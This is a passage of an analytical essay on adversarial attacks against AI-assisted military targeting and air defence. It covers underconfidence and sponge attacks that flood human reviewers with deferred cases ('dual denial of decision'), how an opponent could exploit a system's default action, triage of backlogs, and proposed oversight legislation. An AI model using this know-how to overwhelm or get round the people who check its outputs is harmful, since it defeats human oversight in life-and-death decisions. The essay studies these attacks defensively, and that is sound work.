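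The backlog also outlasts the attack. When deferral falls back to 5 per cent, the officer can clear only 30 old cases an hour on top of the new ones, so each hour of the heavier attack takes another hour to recover from. The officer can instead keep up by cutting each check to 30 seconds. The backlog then clears, and a supervisor who monitors only its length will see no problem even if the checks have become careless.

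### Dual denial of decision

Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022), in *DDoD*, named this kind of attack "dual denial of decision". It aims to exhaust both the computer and the human, using underconfidence attacks to make the system call in the person. The system's low confidence may also influence the person's judgement. Tag and colleagues argue that the human is harder to defend, because an organisation can add computers much more easily than trained people.

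The idea grew out of the sponge attack, in which an input makes a model use as much energy or time as possible. In a test by Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Tag and colleagues, the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Limiting the number of requests doesn't stop such an attack, because the attack needs no extra requests. Language systems are especially vulnerable, since some texts can take far more computation than others. Capping the time spent on each input would contain the damage, but the system would then need a rule for inputs that reach the cap.

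Tag and colleagues proposed the combined attack but ran no experiment. They describe how it might work in medical diagnosis, traffic enforcement, passport control, driving and lending, and say that nobody had yet verified whether one input could affect machine and human at once. Part of their argument about the human rests on older research, which found that performance declines significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

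Obadinma and colleagues later supplied part of the missing evidence. Their underconfidence attacks lowered a classifier's confidence enough that it would send a reviewer too many cases to handle. Their tests did not include a reviewer, so it is still unknown how quickly a real operator would tire, start to rush or switch the system off.

### AI advice under time pressure

A few experiments have tested how people use AI advice when time is short. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that extra time weakened anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Giving people more time when the AI had low confidence, and explaining this arrangement to them, improved their decisions in cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. The benefit depends on accurate confidence scores, because an overconfidence attack would remove the extra time from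 the cases that need it.

Using logic puzzles, Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2024) found that time pressure changed which forms of AI help were most useful, and that people who relied on the AI too much used that help differently from others. A display that works well in an unhurried trial may therefore be the wrong one for a crew with seconds to act.

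Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task was closer to military work, but every participant had a short time limit, so there was no unhurried group for comparison. None of these experiments combined a deadline, an attacker and a trained crew.

The warning about the limits of human approval that Oliverio reports was given to Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including campaigners from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch and a research fellow in applied ethics. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers. Their testimony is informed opinion, not a measurement of how well operators check targets.

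The pace of the Iran campaign, about 1,000 targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, makes the warning plausible. If a proper check of a target took half an hour, 21 people would have to be checking targets at all times. A large headquarters could supply them, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were poor.

Pentagon investigators preliminarily found a targeting mistake by the US military in the strike on the school in Minab, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. There is no public finding that Iranian interference was to blame, so the strike isn't evidence of a successful deception. Members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Such checks can fail even without enemy interference.

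### Who bears the cost of each response

The system needs a default action for when time runs out. Holding fire endangers anyone an armed drone would hit, while firing endangers the people in a misidentified aircraft. An opponent who learns the default can also exploit it. If the system always lets uncertain tracks pass, an attacker only has to make it uncertain, not convince it that the track is friendly. Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. Tag and colleagues warn that a car that suddenly returns control to its driver at high speed could cause a fatal accident.

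Delay gives the sensor and the officer more time, but it leaves some people in danger for longer. In planned targeting, these may be troops within range of a weapon that the strike would have destroyed. Civilians near a wrongly chosen target benefit from the delay. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a much longer delay, with an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have agreed on safeguards.

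Triage means checking the cases where a check is most likely to prevent serious harm. If 90 cases are deferred each hour and an officer has time to check 60, the other 30 go unchecked, and the people affected by those cases bear the risk. If the officer always takes the oldest case first, after three hours they will be checking tracks that appeared an hour earlier. Taking the newest first keeps most checks timely but leaves the backlog unchecked. An opponent may also learn what makes a case look unimportant, so the officer should use a few checks on cases chosen at random.

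A commander can also limit the number of cases per operator. Adding a second officer would reduce each operator's load during an attack from 150 to 75 per cent, but the armed forces would have to pay for the extra staff and training. Without more staff, a limit means handling fewer targets a day. This is possible when the commander sets the pace, but a battery's crew can't control how many drones arrive in an attack.

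The Pentagon presents speed as a major benefit of AI. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) credited AI with reducing the time needed to synchronise targeting in US Central Command's area. Saving time doesn't necessarily save lives, but slow decisions can kill. Suppose a one-minute check prevents one wrong shot in every thousand engagements, and that shot would have killed all 200 people on an airliner. The check prevents an average of 0.2 deaths per engagement. If the delay also lets an armed drone through once in 20 engagements, and each such drone kills five people, it causes an average of 0.25 deaths per engagement.

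With these invented numbers, the crew should fire without the check. If a wrong shot were twice as likely, as it might be near a busy air route, the check would be worth making. The case for it would be much weaker over a front line with no civil traffic. A check usually does less harm before a planned strike than during an air raid, because most buildings will still be there in an hour, though a mobile launcher about to fire is an exception.

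A bill in Congress makes a similar distinction. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight whenever the military intentionally uses an AI-enabled weapon to kill. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defence systems would be exempt. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but it would presumably also cover Patriot, which misclassified coalition aircraft in 2003. A crew with several minutes to identify an aircraft could still use a second source, even if the law didn't require it.
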